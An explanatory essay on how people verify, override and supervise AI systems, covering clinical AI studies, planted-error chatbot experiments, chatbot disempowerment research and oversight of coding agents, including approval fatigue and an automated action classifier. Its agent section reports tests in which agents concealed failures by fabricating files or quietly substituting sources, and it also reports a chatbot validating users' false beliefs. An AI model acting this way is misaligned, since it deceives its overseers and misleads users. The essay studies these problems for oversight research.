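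Osano calls the resulting problem verification instability. The usual proposal, that AI will generate and people will verify, works where a bounded check exists. Elsewhere, verifying takes a skill that people may have acquired only by doing the work they now hand over. He concludes that students should delegate only work they can verify, so a student who can check a routine integration may hand over routine integrations.

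Osano did not test this argument with an experiment, and leaves open whether students could acquire the skill in some other way. The argument also seems too strict outside a classroom. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, even when no formal check exists. An organisation can also safely delegate work that a particular employee cannot check if someone else there can, much as the physician relies on the pathologist.

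Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* describes a related argument about whole organisations by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. They argue that as AI drives the cost of doing work towards zero, people's capacity to check it becomes the limit. If a report takes one minute to generate and 20 minutes to check, one person can produce about 23 checked reports in an eight-hour day. Instant generation would raise that only to 24.

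Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, say they observed such a shift among students and staff at a German university of applied sciences. They ran three surveys over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each included four mathematical problems, from 20% of 150 to a profit-maximisation problem with constraints. The figures for the profit problem were:

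| Survey | Thought their solution was correct | Said they could prove it | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Second | 81.3% | 63.6% | 46.7% |
| Third | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% |

These numbers suggest growing overconfidence. They give little evidence of a verification bottleneck, since the share who said they could prove their answer fell on the two easiest problems, from 100% to 90.9% and from 94.4% to 81.0%, but rose on the hardest. A better study is needed, because one person changes most of these figures by about five points, the groups changed between surveys, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They also didn't test whether participants could prove their answers. The paper reports its most striking result, the final accuracy, as 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another.

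It does report one plausible detail about what people do when they can't check an answer themselves, which is that the share who used AI to check correctness rose from 52% in the first survey to about 70% in the second and third. AI critics can help people find mistakes, but *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model checking its own work will not catch errors it makes consistently. AI systems may also do little checking on their own. In *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific work, checking made up between 2.7% and 11.4% of the code blocks the agents ran, depending on the model, and some of that was routine defensive programming.

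### Proofs checked by machine

Osano's example of a proof step that only a competent mathematician can validate has a large exception. If a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can test every step against fixed rules. The person who runs the checker doesn't have to follow the proof at all, which is about as little understanding as verification can require. This kind of verification became a practical matter for mathematicians and computer scientists in the autumn of 2026.

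In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. 3-SAT belongs to the same family of problems as the three-colouring that Fok and Weld used to illustrate certificates. Finding a solution therefore takes less time than most researchers had assumed, but the result doesn't show that finding one is as easy as checking one, which is the separate question of P versus NP.

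A Lean certificate settles whether the formal statement follows from its assumptions. People still have to read that statement and decide whether it says what they meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. They write:

For every number n, there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime.

The statement should also require p to be larger than n. Without that condition, the pair 3 and 5 satisfies it for every n, and Lean will accept a one-line proof that is valid but establishes almost nothing. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so a formula with division in it may not mean what a mathematician would assume.

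Checking the statement is far less work than checking the proof, since a theorem that takes a few lines to state may need hundreds of pages to prove. But the checker must know the subject, because only a reader who expects a condition will notice that it is missing. Osano's point about competence therefore still applies, but to a much shorter text.

Mathematicians also study proofs after their correctness has been established. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) notes that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts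 have also gone through and understood it.

The second fact adds little to anyone's confidence that the theorem is true, but it matters for what people can do next. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and lost their support when it was disproved. To find out which of them still hold for some other reason, researchers have to understand why the hypothesis is false, and a certificate doesn't help them do that.

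## Disagreeing with an AI system

A biopsy would settle the physician's question, but she will take one only if she is willing to go against an AI system that has classified the patch as harmless. To disagree, she has to form her own view, notice that it conflicts with the system's answer, judge which is more likely to be right, and act on that judgement.

Each step can fail separately. If she reads the system's answer before she looks closely at the patch, she may never form a view that could conflict with it. If she does suspect melanoma, she may read about a waxy surface and a sharp border and decide that she saw these all along. She may notice the conflict and wrongly conclude that the system is more likely to be right. Or she may rightly trust her own judgment and still let the patient go, because the hospital has just paid for the system. In all four cases, the chart shows only that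 she accepted the suggestion.

A rejection is just as hard to interpret. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper, which has a company-affiliated author, argues that each override records an expert's preference, which developers could use to train better systems. Most people instead take such figures as a sign of poor alerts and tired clinicians. The paper's argument holds only if the clinician considered the alert, because dismissing an alert unread expresses no view about the patient.

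In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists who used an AI tool to read scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists who hovered the cursor over about 26% of the tool's alerts agreed with 91% of the clots it flagged. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over only 8% of alerts and among those who hovered over 45%. The researchers suggest that radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the tool, while those who hovered most were checking it.

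### A chatbot with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants worked on seven puzzles, and those with AI could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each one. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

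In Study 1, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to it. People with access opened the chat for a little over half of the puzzles. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including the puzzles where they never opened the chat. Their confidence in their answers averaged 77.0 out of 100, 11.7 points higher than without AI. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

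Study 2 gave 485 people access to the chatbot and limited about half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows what people did when they opened the chat. The last column, calculated from the published rates, covers every puzzle on which people consulted the chatbot, whereas Berger and colleagues calculated d′ only from disagreements.

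| Condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Overrode wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 25.4% | 0.19 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 27.7% | −0.14 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 42.3% | 1.22 |

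Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles. In Study 2, each person did one puzzle without AI, and accuracy on it was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. But people were bad at telling correct advice from wrong advice with or without the limit, and the study found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well they did this.

Pay and feedback helped more. People overrode twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more correct ones, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The same people received both, so we can't tell which one mattered. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without AI.

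### Surrender or reasonable trust

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as cognitive surrender. They overrode it and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. Surrender is supposed to mean minimal scrutiny, but people's answers don't show how much scrutiny they applied. The measure therefore includes people who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, and omits those who copied a correct answer without reading it.

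The 79.8% in Study 1 also includes people who would have been wrong anyway. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one the puzzle tempts people to give, and people without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8% of them. If it had no effect when they left the chat closed, then its effect when they opened it was:

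14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points

That is a large effect, but it is only about a third of the headline figure.

Deferring to the chatbot also helped on balance. Accuracy rose by 25.2 points when the chatbot was correct, so access to it would help on average if it were right more than 36% of the time. Even in this experiment, where it was wrong about half the time, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. Wharton Executive Education (2026), which summarises the study for managers, identifies deference to AI as the danger, but the same deference produced these gains.

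Shaw and Nave themselves call surrender "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. As with the film questions, people who were used to a reliable chatbot had some reason to believe this one.

How people act when they have reason to doubt can help distinguish surrender from reasonable trust. Reasonable trust should weaken when the source has made mistakes, when errors would do more harm, and when checking is easy. These puzzles were easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. In Study 3, people who had just learned that some of their answers were wrong still followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers. This is the best evidence for surrender in the three experiments, though seven puzzles gave people little time to learn. The same people also overrode the chatbot twice as often as those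 without pay or feedback, so their trust did respond to the evidence, but not enough.

### When overriding helps

If all mistakes are equally serious, overriding an AI system improves the result only when the person is more likely than the AI to be right in the cases where they disagree. Overall accuracy is not enough to establish this, because the person may do much better in some of those cases than in others.

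In the earlier example of a hundred patches, the physician and the AI system differed on 35. She was right on 10 of them and the system on 25. If she always overrode it, she would score 70, and if she always followed it, she would score 85. But suppose that in eight of the 35, the patient mentions a recent change that she left out of her description, and she is right in six of those eight. If she overrides the system in those eight cases and follows it in the other 27, her score is:

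60 + 6 + 23 = 89

That beats the system by four, even if her own diagnoses don't improve. She only has to recognise the cases where she has knowledge the system lacks.

People often keep their own answer without such an advantage. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI contradicted a person's wrong answer in 21% of all cases and a person's right answer in 13%, so the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. People would have been right just as often if they had always switched to the AI's answer, but they switched only some of the time and were right in about 52%.

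*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, finds that judges often override algorithms' recommendations. In one study it describes, only some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. The review suggests that these judges may be better at picking out what matters in the additional information they have.

A person who rejects a wrong answer may still not find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. Someone who recognises that the AI's answer is wrong but has no better one may do best to suspend judgement.

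When one mistake is much worse than the other, a person can be right to override an AI system even if they think it is probably correct. For example, a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy, so a physician can be right to order a biopsy of a lesion that the system classifies as benign.

### Two per cent of scans

The most favourable evidence on overriding an AI system comes from a study by researchers at the US health system Northwell Health, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that they compared an AI tool's output with radiologists' readings of 32,501 scans and found that the two differed on 2.2% of them. Chest radiologists then reviewed all of these disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

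| Disagreement | Reviewers sided with the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The AI flagged a clot and the radiologist reported none | 85.6% |
| The radiologist reported a clot and the AI flagged none | 89.8% |

Based on the published rates, about three quarters of the disagreements were over clots that only the radiologist reported. If the radiologists had always deferred to the AI, they would have missed 15% of the confirmed clots, even though their accuracy would have fallen by only about 1.7 percentage points. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* uses the study to argue that a person's value lies in these rare, hard cases.

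These radiologists easily met the condition for overriding, while the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets on average didn't. Skill and the quality of the AI probably explain part of the difference, but so does how the researchers counted disagreements. Berger and colleagues counted one whenever the AI contradicted a person's initial judgement. The Northwell radiologists worked with the AI's output available, so if it changed a radiologist's mind, the scan counted as agreement. The remaining disagreements were those where the radiologist kept a different view, presumably with good reason.

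This also limits what we can conclude from the 88.7%. If the AI missed a clot and the radiologist went along with it, the reviewers never saw the scan. The radiologists were usually right when they overrode the AI, but they may have accepted some of its errors. The reviewers were also radiologists, so they may have shared some of the original readers' blind spots.

People can become less likely to override an AI system over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at a large academic health system. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year after its introduction, and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or begun to defer to it without checking. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, but that is a coarse measure of whether individual readings were correct.

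Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they are unlikely to be typical. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the later scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved a real clot.

### Rejecting good advice

People can wrongly override an AI as well as wrongly defer to it. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily. In contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, though this preference weakened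 when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

People can rely too little on algorithms without disliking them. A physician may reject an algorithm's good advice because she overrates her own first impression, and she might reject a colleague's advice just as readily. *Man and machine* describes one experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, such advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

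*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which people answered questions in teams with AI, found little aversion to AI. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both of the answers the AI systems had given. Even highly confident people kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time. This deference helped, as people alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, while the teams got 81.7%. The teams also beat the score of about 75% they would have had by always choosing the better of their AI systems for each question. People seldom replaced the AI answers, but they improved the teams' results by choosing well between them.

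A hospital may not notice when its physicians reject good advice from an AI system. Suppose the system correctly suggests that a patch is harmless, but the physician overrules it and orders a biopsy. The laboratory reports a benign growth, and everyone is relieved. Few people will call the biopsy an error, although the patient did not need it.

### Beliefs and values

The condition for overriding assumes there is a right answer. If the physician asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, perhaps nobody can say whether she or the chatbot is right, but she can still end up acting on a judgement that isn't her own.

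In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could disempower someone. Language models sorted the conversations into three categories.

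| Category | What the conversation involves | Severe potential | Signs that the harm had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions or messages | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

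These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Risk also varied by subject, with moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

Disagreement failed at different steps. In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was the AI validating what the user already believed. One group of users thought that other people were watching them, and the AI agreed. These users had a view of their own, but the AI said nothing that conflicted with it. In the other two categories, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" or "what should I say" and often accepted the reply, so the AI supplied the view they might otherwise have formed themselves. Users rarely pushed back on the AI's moral verdicts, and somewhat more often on its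 advice about what to do. Some sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and regretted them, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential in any category received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, partly because those signs included expressions of regret. People who believe something false usually don't know it, so their satisfaction isn't evidence that the advice was good.

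The rates are approximate. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's classifications with people's, more than 95% were within one level of each other, but the scale had only four levels. They examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't see what people later did or regretted. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

People don't simply want an AI that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. A questionnaire established which values mattered most to each person, and so which option those values favoured. Three AI advisers then gave their recommendations:

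| Adviser's decision | Adviser's reasons |
|---|---|
| The favoured option | The person's own values |
| The favoured option | A competing value |
| The opposite option | The person's own values |

When people chose which adviser to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option they favoured. Neither of the other two advisers was chosen as often. People may have wanted to hear a different conclusion, but from an adviser with the same values. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have preferred the option that was counted as the opposite.

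That preference weakened when people considered giving the advisers new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting the AI act on their behalf.

### When the AI argues back

An AI can also try to change someone's mind. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on people's views by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect.

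The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. Information can be a good reason to change one's mind, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A person can't easily check a dozen factual claims in one conversation, and may instead judge the argument by how well supported it seems.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with an AI reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Those people would have been worse off holding firm. The physician likewise shouldn't measure her independence by how often she resists. She has a reason to change her mind if the system points out a feature of the patch that she overlooked,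 but not if it only repeats its diagnosis with more confidence.

### Disagreeing with colleagues as well

When the physician disagrees with the AI system, she may also be disagreeing with the hospital that chose it, a head of department who recommends it, and colleagues who accept its suggestions. Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which people judged the lengths of lines after several others secretly working with Asch had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about 37% of the time, although they almost never made such mistakes alone. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often.

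Asch's experiments involved no AI and no employer, and the right answer was obvious. A physician who is unsure of a diagnosis could be easier to sway, especially if she expects to work with the same people for years. Still, Asch's participants conformed less when they had a single ally, so it may help her to know that one colleague also doubts the system.

A clinician's incentives may favour agreeing with the system. If she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is more visibly hers than if she had followed it like everyone else. A hospital further discourages disagreement if it requires a written explanation for every override but none for accepting a suggestion. She may therefore correctly judge that the system is wrong and still not override it.

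Some laws try to protect that last step. According to the World Economic Forum essay, the EU's AI Act requires that a designated person be able to override a high-risk system's output, and a Malaysian proposal would require reviewers to have the authority and competence to overrule the system. Legal authority doesn't remove the social pressure against using it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that, among radiologists using the same tool in the same health system, some rejected half of the clots it flagged while others accepted nearly all of them. Women were six percentage points less likely than men to override it. The data don't establish whether social pressure, skill or something else explains these differences.

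Colleagues are more useful as a check if they haven't seen the AI's answer. If ten colleagues have read the AI's answer that the patch is harmless, their agreement may be little more than one opinion repeated. Berger and colleagues examined a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. They simulated it by combining judgements that people had made without AI advice. The method was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

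| When the person and the AI disagree | One person sees the AI's advice | A second person decides independently |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person rejected fewer wrong answers but accepted many more correct ones, and correct ones were more common. On these average figures, the second person would be right in about 62% of disagreements, which is no better than always taking the AI's answer. But the choice of person matters. Compared with receiving AI advice, low performers gained 17 percentage points when a high performer broke the tie and lost about one point when another low performer did. The physician would therefore do well to show the patch to the best dermatologist available before mentioning what the system suggested.

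## Supervising AI agents while they work

So far the physician has judged one answer at a time. An AI agent carries out many steps with little human direction. It might search records, run programs, fill in forms and send messages, and it may already have acted on a result by the time she sees it.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that this gives one person several roles. She wants the task done, approves the agent's actions along the way, and is the safety check on those actions. The hospital with the CT tool could split such roles between several people, but someone using an agent usually has all of them, and her wish to finish the task works against careful checking.

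### One run, from plan to report

Suppose the physician asks an agent to search her clinic's records for patients who had a biopsy more than a month ago and never came for a follow-up visit, and to send each of them a reminder. The laboratory system lists 214 biopsy patients, but the appointment system spells 31 of their names differently. The agent can't match those 31 and drops them.

| Point in the run | What she sees | What she would need to know |
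|---|---|---|
| Plan | Match biopsy patients to appointments, list those without a follow-up, send reminders | What the agent will do with patients it can't match |
| Tool calls (the agent's individual searches and commands) | About 60 of them in four minutes | That one of them dropped 31 patients |
| Permission request | "Run send_reminders.py?" | Who is on the list, what the message says and who is missing |
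| Final report | "Checked 183 patients and sent reminders to the 62 without a follow-up." | That there were 214 patients |

Nothing in the final report is false, but the clinic hasn't checked on 31 people, some of whom may have cancer. The permission request doesn't help, because the script works properly. To catch the mistake at the end, she would have to notice that 183 should have been 214.

She lacks situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what a system is doing now and what it will do next. This is easiest to have at the planning stage, when she has only a page to read and the agent has not done anything yet. But the mismatched names appear only after the agent starts working.

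### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues' main claim is that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities supervision requires. They first point out that an agent produces reasoning traces, plans, tool calls and messages to other agents faster than anyone can review them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. Reading 15,000 lines in a 40-hour week would mean reading more than six lines a minute and doing nothing else.

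Permission requests require people supervising an agent to make many small decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and the company says its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

As people shift from doing the work to approving it, they lose track of what the agent is doing, yet they still have to step in at the rare moments when it matters. This is another case of Bainbridge's irony of automation. They may then rely on the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead them. Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file or quietly replacing a source they couldn't open.

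They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired person's careless approval counts as a success, so the agent could learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without checking.

Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the support for its claims varies.

| Claim | Evidence from people or tests with agents | What they infer |
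|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Developers' accounts and agent makers' own descriptions | That it makes approval unreliable in general |
| Loss of situation awareness | Interviews in which developers felt distant from code an agent wrote | That they will fail in emergencies, as operators of older automation did |
| Misleading reports | Tests in which agents concealed failures | That agents could learn which failures people miss |
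| Loss of skill | Little, since most of the studies concern other AI tools | That long use of agents has the same effect |
| Feedback loop | None | That training on approvals will reward output that discourages scrutiny |

The phrase also covers two different problems. Approval fatigue is clearly an effect of supervising. It builds up within a working session, and a break may cure it. Loss of skill is less clearly an effect of supervising, because it comes from no longer doing the work and would also affect someone who handed everything to an agent and never supervised it.

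### Ninety-seven per cent approved

The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless, and if 97% of them were, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

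The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. Some of it may instead occur because people who click through requests without reading them are more likely to reach their fiftieth request. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own projects. But even 17% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

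Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their checks would have raised the total to 89.6%. The article doesn't give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in the study, which a full comparison would also need.

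Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. By then, many users had stopped reading permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At some point, 62% of users had either switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

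A classifier of this kind wouldn't have helped the physician's clinic, because sending 62 reminders is neither destructive nor suspicious, and the mistake was in who was left out. People seem to check more carefully when asked whether an agent's plan is what they want. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they changed their minds, so 39% isn't the rate at which they caught errors, but it shows that the same people don't approve everything they're shown.

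### The plan as a stand-in for the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. They found four kinds of work: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Once there is a plan, developers tend to assume that the agent followed it.

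Developers in one study put a lot of effort into planning and rarely watched the agent run. When they reviewed the result, several judged it by the plan. One said, "I just look at the plan," and didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a great deal of reading, but other developers gave reasons to doubt that it is reliable. One said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". Another had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

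They used other shortcuts too:

- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although some noted that this depends on the quality of the tests, which the agent may have written itself.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent more where they knew less. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

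One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on his knowing how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but they didn't measure how often the shortcuts let a mistake through.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks, which leave little to watch. Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on these interviews, and Passi is an author of both papers, so the two papers are not independent evidence for their shared conclusion.

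A better plan could make the shortcut safer. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a tool that shows a coding agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria before the developer approves the work. The tool then keeps the accepted plan beside the evidence the agent returns. In the clinic's case, a criterion such as "account for all 214 patients" would have exposed the gap.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

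Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. If each approval counts as a check, oversight of Claude Code falls as users gain experience.

Anthropic reads the figures differently, as a sign that people move from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It points out that more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

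The August experiment weakens the first interpretation. If approving commands by hand catches at most 17% of the dangerous ones, someone who stops doing it loses little protection. Fewer interventions can also mean the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

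But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for the second. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the original default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each step. A person who approves each step can also stop the agent by refusing a request, so part of the rise may only reflect a switch from refusing to interrupting. The Decoder wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

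Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, though such actions may be rare.

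Long turns are also difficult to supervise. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little to supervise, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attentive watching. Human involvement was also lower in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's platform for outside developers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

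So the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight, and selective intervention is plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers could repeat the experiment without permission requests, plant a serious mistake in runs that experienced users had left on automatic, and count how often the users stepped in.

Developers seem to want something between approving every step and approving none. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability, so an agent's developer can choose how often it stops.

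### What would help, and the objections

Mitchell and colleagues want agent developers to treat human attention as scarce. An agent should have clear limits on what it may do without approval, and it should finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. For the decisions that still need a person, they want some steps that deliberately slow the user down. A user might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The physician would then see one screen with the list of patients and the message, instead of sixty commands, and answering the question might lead her to ask whether the list is complete.

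They ask more of the organisations that use agents:

- Plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and give people a break or retraining when they don't.
- Compare an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions.
- Enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- Give oversight to someone who knows the work and doesn't benefit from approving it, and drop targets that reward volume.

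The first of these measures is close to what Anthropic did to its testers. Many of them would still work when the reviewer is tired, while friction on the screen may not. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy whatever the employer measures. Most of the proposals come from research on other systems, and the paper doesn't test them on agents.

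One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures suggest that people do adapt, by changing how they supervise, though it isn't clear that they catch more mistakes as a result.

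They argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because these can also increase misplaced trust and no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session. The last objection they address is that better-aligned AI systems will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that current regulations require oversight anyway, and that training on human preferences relies on the same people whose judgement is in doubt.

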